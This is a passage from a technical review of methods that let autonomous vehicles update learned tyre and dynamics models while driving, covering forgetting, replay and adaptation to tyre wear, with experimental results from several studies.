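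1. Before the drive, calculate a racing line and a set of speed profiles along it, one for each of several values of μ.
2. Drive with the nominal model for the first few seconds, using an initial μ of 1.0. In the small-car simulations this takes 6.2 seconds.
3. After every step, record the difference between the car's measured state and the nominal model's prediction.
4. Use the two networks to calculate the tyre forces, put these into the equations of motion, and compare the result with the recorded differences.
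5. Adjust the output weights, along with two resistance parameters, to reduce the error over the latest 300 steps. The adjustment follows the gradient of the error, averaged with earlier gradients so that noise has less effect.
6. Find the highest force on each learned curve and calculate the grip estimate:

estimated μ = (highest front force + highest rear force) / (m g)

7. Interpolate between the stored speed profiles to get target speeds for this μ, and run MPC with the corrected model.

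The sixth step finds the highest force within the range of slip angles that the car has already reached. This avoids relying on parts of the curve without data, but in gentle driving it would keep the estimate of μ too low. In the earlier example, one degree of slip produced 1,520 N on a tyre that carried 4,000 N. If the car had never exceeded one degree, the estimated μ would be 0.38, when the true value was 0.9. The target speed for the 50 m bend would then be 13.7 m/s. At that speed the bend requires only one degree of slip, so the estimate would stay at 0.38.

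The racing simulations avoid this problem by starting with speeds for a friction coefficient of μ = 1.0, which take the tyres close to their limit. Kalaria and colleagues suggest that future work could guide the car beyond its known limits.

The method was tested on a simulated 1:43-scale car while the peak force of its tyres was reduced. In the table, "True tyre curve" means that the controller received the simulator's parameters. The Gaussian process controller received the true μ to choose its speeds.

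| Controller | Second lap | Third lap | Average distance from racing line | Time off the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 8.34 s | 8.72 s | 14.1 cm | 4.32 s |
| Updated model, fixed speeds | 7.26 s | 7.56 s | 11.0 cm | 2.84 s |
| Updated model and speeds | 7.42 s | 7.76 s | 8.3 cm | 0.46 s |
| Gaussian process | 7.44 s | 7.84 s | 9.9 cm | 0.62 s |
| True tyre curve | 7.40 s | 7.72 s | 5.1 cm | 0 s |

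Updating the target speeds as well as the model made laps up to 0.2 seconds slower but reduced the time spent off the track by 84%, because the fixed speeds were too high for the tyres' grip in the bends. This comparison isolates the effect of the target speeds more clearly than the Oschersleben test, because both controllers learned the tyres' behaviour in the same way. The networks took about 0.05 seconds per cycle, compared with 0.3 for the Gaussian process.

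In this simulated test, grip declined steadily over about four laps of eight seconds each. A tyre's life of 1,000 hours is more than 100,000 times as long. The test shows that the method can follow a change while the car drives at the limit on every lap. It doesn't cover weeks of gentle driving, when new data would keep adjusting the small-angle part of each curve. The 80 output weights are shared across all slip angles, so those adjustments could also move the peak of the curve, and there would be no measurements near the peak to correct it.

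In one further simulation, friction dropped suddenly to represent heavy rain. The car with an updated model crossed the outer edge of the track at first, then slowed enough to stay within it, while the car without updates lost control several times. In another, a full-size car in the CARLA simulator drove on slopes with sensor noise while friction gradually declined. Without model updates, it left the track and hit an obstacle about a minute after the decline began.

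### Sorting tyre-force errors into cells

SPLIT, by Li and colleagues, learns only tyre-force errors and holds the mass, geometry, yaw inertia and air drag fixed. Its residual model therefore needs three inputs instead of the usual five (forward speed, sideways speed, yaw rate, steering and torque). If each input were divided into ten intervals, covering every combination would take 1,000 cells instead of 100,000.

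Many of those combinations can't occur or would be unsafe, so SPLIT leaves them out. In the main simulation, it excludes slip angles above 0.18 radians (10 degrees), differences between front and rear slip angles above 0.10 radians, and forces beyond the assumed friction limit. It divides the rest into about 1,200 cells, each 0.02 radians wide along both slip-angle axes, and stores up to ten measurements in each.

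To decide whether a measurement is worth storing, SPLIT calculates how much it would add to the cell's coverage:

gain = k(z, z) − k(z, Z) K⁻¹ k(Z, z)

Here z is the new input, Z the inputs already in the cell, and K their kernel matrix. The formula for the gain is the variance formula of a Gaussian process without the noise term. If the cell contains one measurement and its kernel value with the new one is 0.5, the gain is 0.75. If the kernel value is 0.99, the gain is only 0.02, because the two inputs are almost the same. A cell with free space accepts any measurement whose gain exceeds a threshold. A full cell holds ten measurements, and a new one replaces the stored measurement with the smallest gain only if its own gain is larger.

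Each cell has its own Gaussian process. To predict the tyre-force error at a new input, SPLIT combines the cells' predictions, giving more weight to those with less variance:

1/variance = sum of 1/varianceᵢ − (K − 1)/variance₀

mean = variance × sum of (meanᵢ/varianceᵢ)

In these two formulas, K is the number of cells, and variance₀ is the prediction's variance without any data. Suppose variance₀ is 1, a nearby cell predicts 0.5 with a variance of 0.1, and a distant cell has no useful data, so it predicts 0 with a variance of 1. The distant cell has no effect, so the combined prediction is still 0.5 with a variance of 0.1.

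Dividing the data this way makes learning fast. The work of inverting a kernel matrix grows with the cube of its size, so inverting a matrix for 4,151 measurements takes about 70 million times as much work as inverting one for ten. An update in SPLIT took less than 0.2 milliseconds, regardless of how much data it had stored. Updates eventually took over 20 seconds in a comparison method that re-evaluated its entire data set.

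Each method ran for ten laps on a simulated 2.3 km course. The nominal controller took 109.35 seconds per lap. SPLIT took 103.55 seconds on its first lap and 98.6 on its tenth, while the comparison method's best lap was 104.75. By the tenth lap, SPLIT had stored 4,151 measurements and the comparison method 361, so SPLIT's advantage probably came largely from using more of the data.

Besides the races on the 579 m concrete track described earlier, Li and colleagues put their electric test vehicle through three emergency manoeuvres on concrete:

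- **Double lane change at 14 m/s.** With the nominal controller, the vehicle hit cones. SPLIT learned from less than ten seconds of that run and cleared the course on the next attempt.
- **Obstacle avoidance at 10 m/s.** The nominal controller lost its path during the second lane change. SPLIT completed the manoeuvre using less than a minute of data from the racetrack.
- **Braking and swerving.** The vehicle had to slow from 14 to 5 m/s within 20 m while changing lanes. The nominal controller hit cones on both sides. SPLIT, again with racetrack data, steered less sharply and avoided them.

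The last two results support the choice of inputs. A swerve and a racetrack bend can involve the same slip angles and torques, so measurements from one help with the other. However, each controller drove each manoeuvre only once, and none of these tests included a change in the tyres or the road.

Tyre wear would be harder for SPLIT, because its storage rule ignores the measured response. The gain depends only on where a measurement lies, so SPLIT would discard a reading from a worn tyre if it already had one from a new tyre in nearly the same place, even if the force had fallen by hundreds of newtons. As the rule became more selective in the real races, updates fell from 700 in the first learning lap, about one for every two control steps, to 85 in the tenth, or one in 16. The vehicle that learned the lane change in under ten seconds used only data from that run. If its cells had been full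 of old measurements, the same amount of driving would probably have changed the model much less.

Favouring newer measurements would let SPLIT adapt to wear, but it could then lose information about manoeuvres the car rarely makes. The racing controller's friction limit would also need to change, because it still uses the peak force D of the nominal tyre model, and the residual model corrects only the predicted motion.

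### Adjusting only the last layer

A neural network can learn more complicated effects than a tyre curve, but retraining all of it while driving is slow. Levy, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, therefore adjust a few numbers in its last layer. Their vehicle is a full-size Polaris buggy for sand, mud, gravel and grass. A physical model estimates its tyre forces, and a network with a memory of recent driving predicts a correction:

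correction = [(w₁ + θ₁) W₁ + (w₂ + θ₂) W₂ + …] Φ + b + θ_b

Φ is the output of the network's earlier layers, and W₁, W₂ and so on are alternative versions of the last layer. Training sets all these layers, along with the weights w and the offset b. Only the values θ change during a drive. The formula is linear in θ, so a Kalman filter can update θ much as it updates tyre stiffness. MAGIC-VFM, the camera-based method described earlier, likewise adapts a few numbers that multiply the outputs of a fixed network.

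The filter runs five times a second:

1. Predict the next 0.2 seconds of motion with the current θ.
2. Compare the predicted forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate with the measured ones.
3. Calculate how each θ influenced the prediction, including its effect on later steps.
4. Correct θ in proportion to the error and the filter's gain. At very low speeds, shrink the correction almost to zero.

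Levy and colleagues choose the last-layer versions by meta-learning, which trains a model to predict well after adapting. They recorded 9.5 hours of autonomous driving and cut it into about 1.7 million overlapping pieces. On each piece, the filter adapts for 20 seconds and the model then predicts the next five. Training reduces this prediction error by adjusting the network, the last-layer versions and the filter's settings, including Q and R. The engineer therefore doesn't have to tune the speed of adaptation by hand.

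But a Q trained this way suits changes that matter within 25 seconds, such as driving from packed to loose sand. Training gives no reward for carrying a correction over from one week to the next, and θ starts at zero whenever the filter starts. Given enough cornering, the filter could compensate for worn tyres during each drive, but it would have to relearn the correction every time.

In the real-world test, the buggy made four runs with each model, each run consisting of three laps of a figure-of-eight course with extra bends. The baseline model was trained on the same data but without meta-learning, and it did not adapt.

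| Average per run | Fixed model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Error after five seconds | 4.88 m | 3.10 m |
| Time outside the track limits | 5.32 s | 0.57 s |
| Time beyond the rollover limit | 6.64 s | 0.85 s |
| Time to finish | 154.6 s | 130.9 s |

The adapted model made the vehicle both safer and faster. Its prediction error was about 11% of the distance covered in five seconds, compared with 19% for the fixed model. Part of that difference may come from the driving, because each model was tested on the drives that used it, and the erratic drives with the fixed model were probably harder to predict.

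The benefit of meta-learning was less consistent in simulations on four maps, with 25 runs per controller on each. The network had been trained on data from the real buggy, which moved differently from the simulated vehicle. On gentle terrain with few obstacles, the average error was 7.19 m without adaptation, 4.54 m with adaptation of an ordinary network and 2.96 m with adaptation of the meta-learned one. On steep terrain with many obstacles, both adapted models had an average error of about 4.65 m.

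Better predictions also made the vehicle slower on the steep maps. It took 22 to 23% longer to finish with the meta-learned model than with the fixed one, but spent less time beyond its rollover limit. The planner was probably rejecting fast routes that the fixed model had wrongly predicted to be safe. Judging these controllers by completion time alone would have favoured the least accurate model.

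These experiments tested unfamiliar ground and a mismatch between a real vehicle and a simulated one. The surface changed as the buggy moved, but the tests did not follow a slow change in the vehicle. Levy and colleagues also point out that the filter needs excitation. Shrinking the correction at low speed does not help on a motorway, where driving is fast but straight and provides little excitation.

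### Retraining a whole network

Some controllers update an entire neural network while driving. The Toyota Research Institute's *Drifting with Unknown Tires* (2024) describes an MPC with a neural model of the whole car's dynamics that keeps learning as the car drives. The controller made a nearly unmodified Lexus LC 500 drift, which earlier controllers with physical models had failed to do on this car. The researchers then fitted different tyres, and the model adapted to them.

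The Lexus experiment goes further than the Supra experiment by Djeumou and colleagues because the Lexus updated its model during the manoeuvre, while the Supra's model was retrained between runs. But both experiments tested a sudden change of tyres, and drifting supplied data from the saturated part of the tyre curve that ordinary driving would not.

Updating the policy itself removes the need for a dynamics model. Lemmel, Resch and colleagues (2026), in *Online Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Controllers for Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL*, first train a network to imitate recorded human driving and then improve it by reinforcement learning. A second network, the critic, predicts the total future reward, v. After every step, the method calculates

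δ = reward + 0.99 × (v at the new state) − (v at the old state)

If the critic predicted 10, the car received a reward of 1, and the new prediction is 8, then δ is −1.08, so the step went worse than expected. The method then changes the policy's weights to make its recent actions less likely, whereas a positive δ would make them more likely. An action's influence on this change halves about every 11 steps after it is taken.

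This signal is less specific than a prediction error. An unexpected yaw rate comes directly from the tyre forces, but a low reward might result from poor grip, a badly timed turn or an inaccurate critic. The policy therefore has to change in tiny steps, and Lemmel and colleagues multiply each change by 10⁻⁶.

Three types of network improved over ten laps of fine-tuning in a simulated racing game. One policy that had left the road learned to complete the track within five laps. Lemmel and colleagues fine-tuned the best starting policies of two network types on a one-tenth-scale car that followed a taped line. A person took over whenever the car strayed too far. Rewards rose in the first lap, which surprised the researchers, and then levelled off while the results became more consistent.

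The vehicle and the surface stayed the same in both experiments, so the policies were correcting faults from their original training. The earlier study with a sudden steering offset did change the car, but its results were inconclusive. On the small car, the reward depended on a map of the line and an estimate of the car's position. A road car would need a comparable measure of how well it was driving, and on dry, gentle roads that measure might not change as its tyres wore out.

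Lemmel and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the distance between the policy's current weights and its original ones. This keeps a few laps on one track from distorting the policy too much. With worn tyres, the same penalty would keep pulling the policy back towards how it drove on new ones.

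## Learning new conditions without forgetting old ones

A network that trains while the car drives can improve in the bends it takes every day and get worse at the swerve it hasn't made for a year. Machine learning researchers call this loss of earlier accuracy catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights produce the predictions for every manoeuvre. Plain online training repeats one step:

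weights ← weights − γ × gradient of (measured response − predicted response)²

Here γ is a small step size, and the measurements come from the last few seconds or minutes. Nothing in this rule keeps the predictions accurate for other kinds of driving.

In the simplest case, one weight scales the whole tyre curve. Months of gentle driving on worn, stiffer tyres might raise that weight by 10%. The model would then predict 3,740 N at a slip angle of four degrees instead of 3,400 N, even though the car never cornered that hard during those months. Williams and colleagues consider motorway driving a typical cause of forgetting because the car holds its speed and barely steers for hours. Li and colleagues, whose SPLIT method stores measurements in separate cells, describe forgetting as a common problem in online learning.

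### When old data mislead

The standard remedy for forgetting is rehearsal, also called replay, which stores old measurements and mixes them into every update. It works well as long as the car's response stays the same. But if the tyre now produces only 2,640 N at four degrees, every rehearsed measurement of 3,400 N pulls the model's prediction back towards the outdated value. Deleting the old measurements stops this, but they may be the only data on hard cornering.

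Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the best compromise for a single quantity. The estimate is β times the average of n_o old readings plus 1 − β times the average of n_f new ones. If the true value has moved by M since the old readings, and each reading has a noise variance of σ², the expected squared error is

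β²M² + β²σ²/n_o + (1 − β)²σ²/n_f

and the best weight on the old data is

β = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/n_o + σ²/n_f)

Suppose a car has 400 old readings of the force at four degrees, with a noise standard deviation of 200 N. The old readings should then have these weights:

| Change in force since the old readings | With 4 new readings | With 400 new readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 50% |
| 50 N | 79% | 4% |
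| 100 N | 50% | 1% |
| 760 N | 2% | Under 0.1% |

A car that has spent months on a motorway has no new readings at four degrees, so the formula gives the old ones full weight no matter how worn the tyres are. The formula also requires M, which the car can measure only by cornering hard.

### Synthetic manoeuvres with current responses

Williams and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed locally weighted projection regression pseudo-rehearsal (LW-PR²) to keep a network from forgetting rare manoeuvres without rehearsing outdated responses. Ordinary pseudo-rehearsal generates artificial inputs, calculates the network's current output for each, and trains the network to keep producing those outputs. This preserves the old predictions even if the car has changed. LW-PR² instead takes the outputs from a separate model that keeps learning while the car drives.

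The separate model is a collection of 5,645 small linear models, each of which covers a small region of states and commands. Its prediction is a weighted average of theirs, and the weight of local model i at input x is proportional to

exp(−½ (x − cᵢ)ᵀ Dᵢ (x − cᵢ))

where cᵢ is the centre of its region and Dᵢ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. If slip angle were the only input and the region had a width of one degree, a model centred at four degrees would have only 1% of its full influence at one degree. Gentle driving would therefore hardly change it, and this is why the collection is largely immune to forgetting.

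It is too slow to control the car directly. Each prediction takes at least 141,125 arithmetic operations, about 50 times as many as the neural network needs, and the car's MPC makes six million predictions a second. Rehearsal needs only tens or hundreds a second, so the two models can share the work:

1. Before the drive, fit a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell-shaped distributions) to the states and commands in a data set that covers every necessary manoeuvre. The mixture then stays fixed.
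2. During the drive, update the local linear models with each new measurement.
3. Draw synthetic states and commands from the mixture, and use the local models to calculate the car's response to each.
4. Calculate two gradients of the neural network's error: G_L from random samples of the last 10 to 20 seconds of driving, and G_ID from the synthetic examples.
5. Update the network with the combined gradient αG_L + G_ID, where α is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which the combined gradient does not oppose G_ID.

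The last step is needed because errors in recent driving can be so large that they drown out the synthetic examples. Two gradients oppose each other if the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees, so the condition is

(αG_L + G_ID) · G_ID ≥ 0

For example, a network with only two weights might have G_ID = (1, 0) and G_L = (−4, 3). Their sum is (−3, 3), which points partly against G_ID, so the update would make the network worse over the full range of manoeuvres. Multiplying G_L by α = 0.25 before adding gives (0, 0.75). A small step in this direction still improves the fit to recent driving and leaves the error over the full range about the same.

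In practice the protection is less strict, because Williams and colleagues pass the combined gradient to Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight and mixes in earlier gradients. The actual step can therefore point in a somewhat different direction from the one the combined gradient gives.

A more serious limit for worn tyres is that the local models also learn only from the driving the car actually does. After a year of only motorway driving, the local models for hard cornering would still describe new tyres, so what the network had learned about swerving would be a year out of date.

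### What the network had lost

Williams and colleagues tested the method on data from their one-fifth-scale car and in a simulator. The table gives the mean squared prediction error, averaged over roll rate and the three accelerations. "Plain updating" means training only on recent data.

| Test | Fixed network | Plain updating | LW-PR² | Local models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise laps, while learning | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
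| Anticlockwise laps, after learning | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Muddy track | 2.11 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| Simulated laps, with the network in control | 1.84 | 2.49 | 0.65 | Not tested |
| Full day of driving | 3.18 | 2.10 | 2.11 | 1.97 |

The first two rows come from one experiment, designed to provoke forgetting. The networks learned from 100 slow clockwise laps, about 27 minutes of monotonous driving. Williams and colleagues then froze them and tested them on anticlockwise laps from the same day. Plain updating had more than halved the error on clockwise laps, but on anticlockwise laps the updated network had a larger error than one that had never adapted.

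LW-PR² improved on the fixed network in both directions, although its error in sideways acceleration rose slightly on the anticlockwise laps. Williams and colleagues conclude that the method transferred knowledge from one direction to the other. But the network could have improved just by copying the local models, which had the lowest error on the anticlockwise laps, if they were already that accurate before the clockwise training. The comparison does not include their error before that training.

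On the muddy track, an expert drove the car by remote control for five laps, reaching 50 km/h and slip angles above 60 degrees. The mud reduced grip and added over 10 kg to the 21 kg car. Plain updating adapted slightly better than LW-PR², which is consistent with protection of old manoeuvres slowing adaptation a little. The test ended in the mud, so it did not measure how well either network would have predicted the behaviour of a clean car on a dry track.

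The simulated laps were more revealing because the learned model controlled the car. The network had trained on data from the real car, which slides more easily than the simulated one. With LW-PR², the controller adapted within about a lap and drove faster, averaging 32.0 seconds per lap, compared with 34.8 for the fixed network. Both completed all ten laps in each of five trials. With plain updating, the controller consistently failed after one lap, typically by taking a bend too fast and rolling over.

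### A day of natural change

In their last test, Williams and colleagues left the learner running through a 4.5-hour day of testing, during which the car drove itself for just over an hour and covered about 18 km. The track was damp in the morning and had less grip in the afternoon, when it was drier. The batteries ran down between changes, and the tyres gradually wore out. The program saved the network's weights during long pauses and reloaded them afterwards.

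These changes happened at a natural pace, unlike a tyre swap or a lowered friction value in a simulator. LW-PR² reduced the error by 34%, from 3.18 to 2.11, when it learned from the day's data without controlling the car. The version that drove the car used a more cautious learning rate and reduced the error by 20%, to 2.54.

Plain updating had a prediction error of 2.10, which was just as good by that measure alone. But each error came from a measurement the car had just made, so the average covers only current driving and cannot show what the network has forgotten. Plain updating never controlled the real car, and testing it there would have been reckless after the simulated crashes.

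The day's average also does not show how much of the improvement came from adapting to tyre wear. Adaptation had more than halved the error on the clockwise laps, where conditions barely changed, so some of the gain in the field test probably came from correcting faults that were there from the start. Hourly errors and a comparison with a copy of the network frozen at midday would have helped, but separating the effect of worn tyres from that of a drier track would still require fitting new tyres at the end of the day.

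### Which recordings to keep

Most learners that rehearse use real recordings, and need a rule for which ones to delete. Yang and colleagues tested such rules on simulated walking robots whose world models kept training while the robots changed. The table gives one robot's average reward after each change. The varied memory is meant to keep a broad mix of past experience.

| Change to the robot | Keep everything | Newest 10,000 steps | Varied memory |
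|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently dead | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Half strength, on and off | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| None | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Discarding old data helped only after large, permanent changes. Keeping only recent data still lowered the reward when the motors lost 40% of their strength, but raised it when they lost 50%. These thresholds apply to one robot and one learning algorithm, so they are of little use for judging how much wear would justify deleting data collected when the tyres were new.

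The pattern broadly applies to cars. Dry roads return after rain, so age is a poor reason to delete dry recordings. It is a better reason to delete recordings made before the tyres wore down, because tread does not grow back. One of the tests gradually lowered the robot's friction with the ground from 0.7 towards 0.01. Keeping only recent data raised the average reward by 94, but the results varied too much to show that this helped.

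A car's owner knows when it gets new tyres, so the learner could delete its old recordings then. In Yang and colleagues' tests, deleting old recordings once, when a permanent change occurred, worked better than continuously limiting their age. Deleting them could be risky on a real car. Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026), in *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, trained a small race car's policy on four tracks, then moved it to a polished concrete floor with 30 to 39% less friction. When they started there with an empty memory, the car soon drove as badly as it had early in its training.

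Siegert and colleagues kept 5,000 old samples, chosen for variety using each sample's distance from its five nearest neighbours. After 15 minutes of further training on the new floor, the average lap took 10.44 seconds, compared with 10.97 for the better of two conventional controllers. They accepted some forgetting in return for faster adaptation, and did not retest the policy on the earlier tracks.

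A learner can also delete selectively. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) removes an old sample only when a new one arrives close to it. A new reading at four degrees of slip would replace old readings near four degrees and leave those at eight degrees alone. The bins in openpilot's torqued have a similar effect, whereas SPLIT's full cells tend to reject the new reading. Local forgetting needs a sensible definition of "close". If wetness is not among the inputs, readings from a rainy week will replace the dry ones. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) instead ranks old experience by how strongly a change has affected it, and rehearses the least affected first.

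Correcting old data is harder than deleting them. *Interactive Semi-Parametric On-Track Learning for Vehicle Dynamics in Autonomous Racing* recalculates the residual model's training targets whenever the tyre parameters change. If the measured force is 3,400 N and the nominal model predicts 3,300 N, the target is 100 N. If new parameters lower the prediction to 2,600 N, the target becomes 800 N. This is right when the measurement and the new parameters come from the same session. But if the measurement comes from last year's tyres, the larger correction cancels the parameter update, and the combined model predicts the old tyres' force again.

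### Returning quickly to an earlier condition

Forgetting matters less if the car can relearn within seconds. Tsuchiya, Balch and colleagues (2024), in *Online Adaptation of Learned Vehicle Dynamics Model with Meta-Learning Approach*, tried this on a one-tenth-scale car with a method called Continual-MAML. It keeps two sets of weights for the same neural network. The fast weights make the predictions and follow the current surface, while the meta weights serve as a starting point for the next one. The procedure is:

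1. Every 80 milliseconds, adjust the fast weights to reduce the prediction error over the latest 14 time steps, about 0.3 seconds of driving.
2. Every 0.4 seconds, take a trial step from the meta weights using one piece of recent data, and measure the resulting error on another piece. Adjust the meta weights so that this error would have been smaller.
3. When the surface changes, discard the fast weights and start again from the meta weights.

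If the best value of a weight were 1.2 on one surface and 0.8 on the other, a learner that carried its weights across the boundary would start 0.4 away from the best value. Starting from a meta weight near 1.0 would cut that distance by about half on both surfaces.

After the network was trained on a cement floor, the car drove on an oval that was half grippy rubber mat and half the mat's more slippery foam back. In ten tests of 18 laps, the combined error in path and speed averaged 59.0 with a fixed network, 48.6 with plain updating and 44.1 with Continual-MAML. With plain updating, the car seemed to enter the foam at the speed learned on rubber and then had to slow down.

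Tsuchiya and colleagues told Continual-MAML where each boundary was, to test its adaptation separately from its ability to detect a change. The plain updater did not use this information. A fairer comparison would have kept one set of weights for each mat and switched between them at the boundary, much as Beerwerth and colleagues describe earlier work with one Gaussian process per friction level. The car never went back to the cement floor, so the test measured how quickly the network could switch between two recent surfaces, not how well it retained an old one.

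Tread wears gradually, so there is no clear point at which to reset the weights. The method also stores only two short pieces of data at a time, so on a long motorway journey both sets of weights would train only on gentle driving. Levy and colleagues' off-road buggy avoids this problem by adapting only a few last-layer values, but its original model therefore never incorporates permanent changes.

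Murillo-González and Liu (2025), in *Action Flow Matching for Continual Robot Learning*, correct the robot's commands while its model relearns from only the latest measurement. If the robot's motion differs too much from the prediction, a separate network converts each planned command into one that should produce the intended motion. To train that network without data from changed robots, they simulated the result of a random command with the original model, then recorded it as if a different command had caused it.

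Murillo-González and Liu tested a simulated wheeled robot that followed waypoints round two tracks. Its response to commands changed abruptly after 15% of the waypoints and returned to normal after 80%. Their method's average success rate was 81.4%, compared with 47.2% for the best alternative, a fixed physical model. The changes were extreme, and in six of the 11 settings a command to go forwards drove the robot backwards. The robot had to cope when its original response returned, but they did not measure how much its model had forgotten by then.

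The method suits worn tyres poorly for two reasons. It starts correcting only when the error exceeds a threshold, and the error from gradual wear may stay below that threshold until the car has to swerve. The correction also works only if some other command would produce the planned motion, which may not be true once the tyres are saturated.

### A memory of earlier runs

McKinnon and Schoellig (2018), in *Learn Fast, Forget Slow*, keep old data and let the robot's recent motion determine which of them to use. Their 900 kg off-road robot drives the same path repeatedly and stores every run by position along the path. Ten times a second, it does the following:

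1. Update a simple model of the robot's speed and turning response with the latest measurement. The model gives all earlier measurements together the weight of 100 readings, so old ones gradually lose their influence.
2. For each earlier run, fit a model to the stretch of path just covered and compare its predictions with the last three seconds of motion. Reject the run if too many measurements fall outside its predicted range.
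3. Weight each remaining run by how well it explains the recent motion.
4. Take those runs' data from the next stretch of path, combine them with the updated model, and use the result in the MPC. Then discard this local correction and keep only the updated model.

The weight of run j is

(probability of the recent motion under run j) / (probability under the best-matching run)

With 30 independent readings in three seconds, a run whose predictions are off by a quarter of the noise's standard deviation has a weight of about 0.4. If they are off by half a standard deviation, the weight is about 0.02. The method can therefore distinguish quite similar conditions if the robot has just been turning.

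McKinnon and Schoellig first compared predictions over 16 runs of a robot along a 65 m path across sand, gravel and concrete. They loaded the robot with bags of gravel in some runs, and multiplied its turning commands by 0.7 or 1.2 in others. Their method predicted more accurately than two versions of a Gaussian process, especially on the first run in each new condition. Its estimates of its uncertainty were reasonable, while the Gaussian processes sometimes underestimated theirs.

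They then halved the robot's turning commands partway through a circular course and repeated the course eight times. With memory alone, the robot strayed far from its path on the first run because it had no earlier runs to draw on. It did much better on the second, but then improved slowly because its starting model was still wrong. With fast updating alone, it strayed each time the change began, then recovered. Using both gave the smallest errors, because the stored runs covered the road ahead and the robot could prepare for the change.

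That advantage depended on the fault starting at the same place in every run, as it would with a permanent patch of ice. Tyre wear is not tied to a place, but the method could still suit a commuter's car, which takes the same bends every day. As the tyres wore, old runs would match recent motion less well and be given less weight, so nobody would need to choose an age limit. Wet runs from last month could regain weight when it rained. The memory would not help with an emergency swerve, however, because it would contain only runs from the daily route.

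### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for a long time can also lose its ability to adapt, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One sign is a growing share of dead units, which are parts of the network that always output zero and that training can no longer change. In Siegert and colleagues' simulations, slightly over 70% of the units in an ordinary policy network were dead after training on several tracks. On a new track, the network's lap time improved by only 2.9% between the fifth and fifteenth minutes of practice.

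Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives fresh starting weights to the units that contribute least to the output. Combining it with a penalty that keeps the weights from growing and a preference for recent samples limited the share of dead units to 60–65%, and the lap time improved by 6.5%. The real car's network had only about 18% dead units, but Siegert and colleagues did not run the ordinary version on the car for comparison.

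These networks trained for about an hour before moving to the new track, while a car that learned throughout the life of its tyres would train for about 1,000 hours. Over that time, resetting units could also cause forgetting. If the car spent months on a motorway, a unit that responds only in hard cornering would seem to contribute nothing, and the method might reset it.
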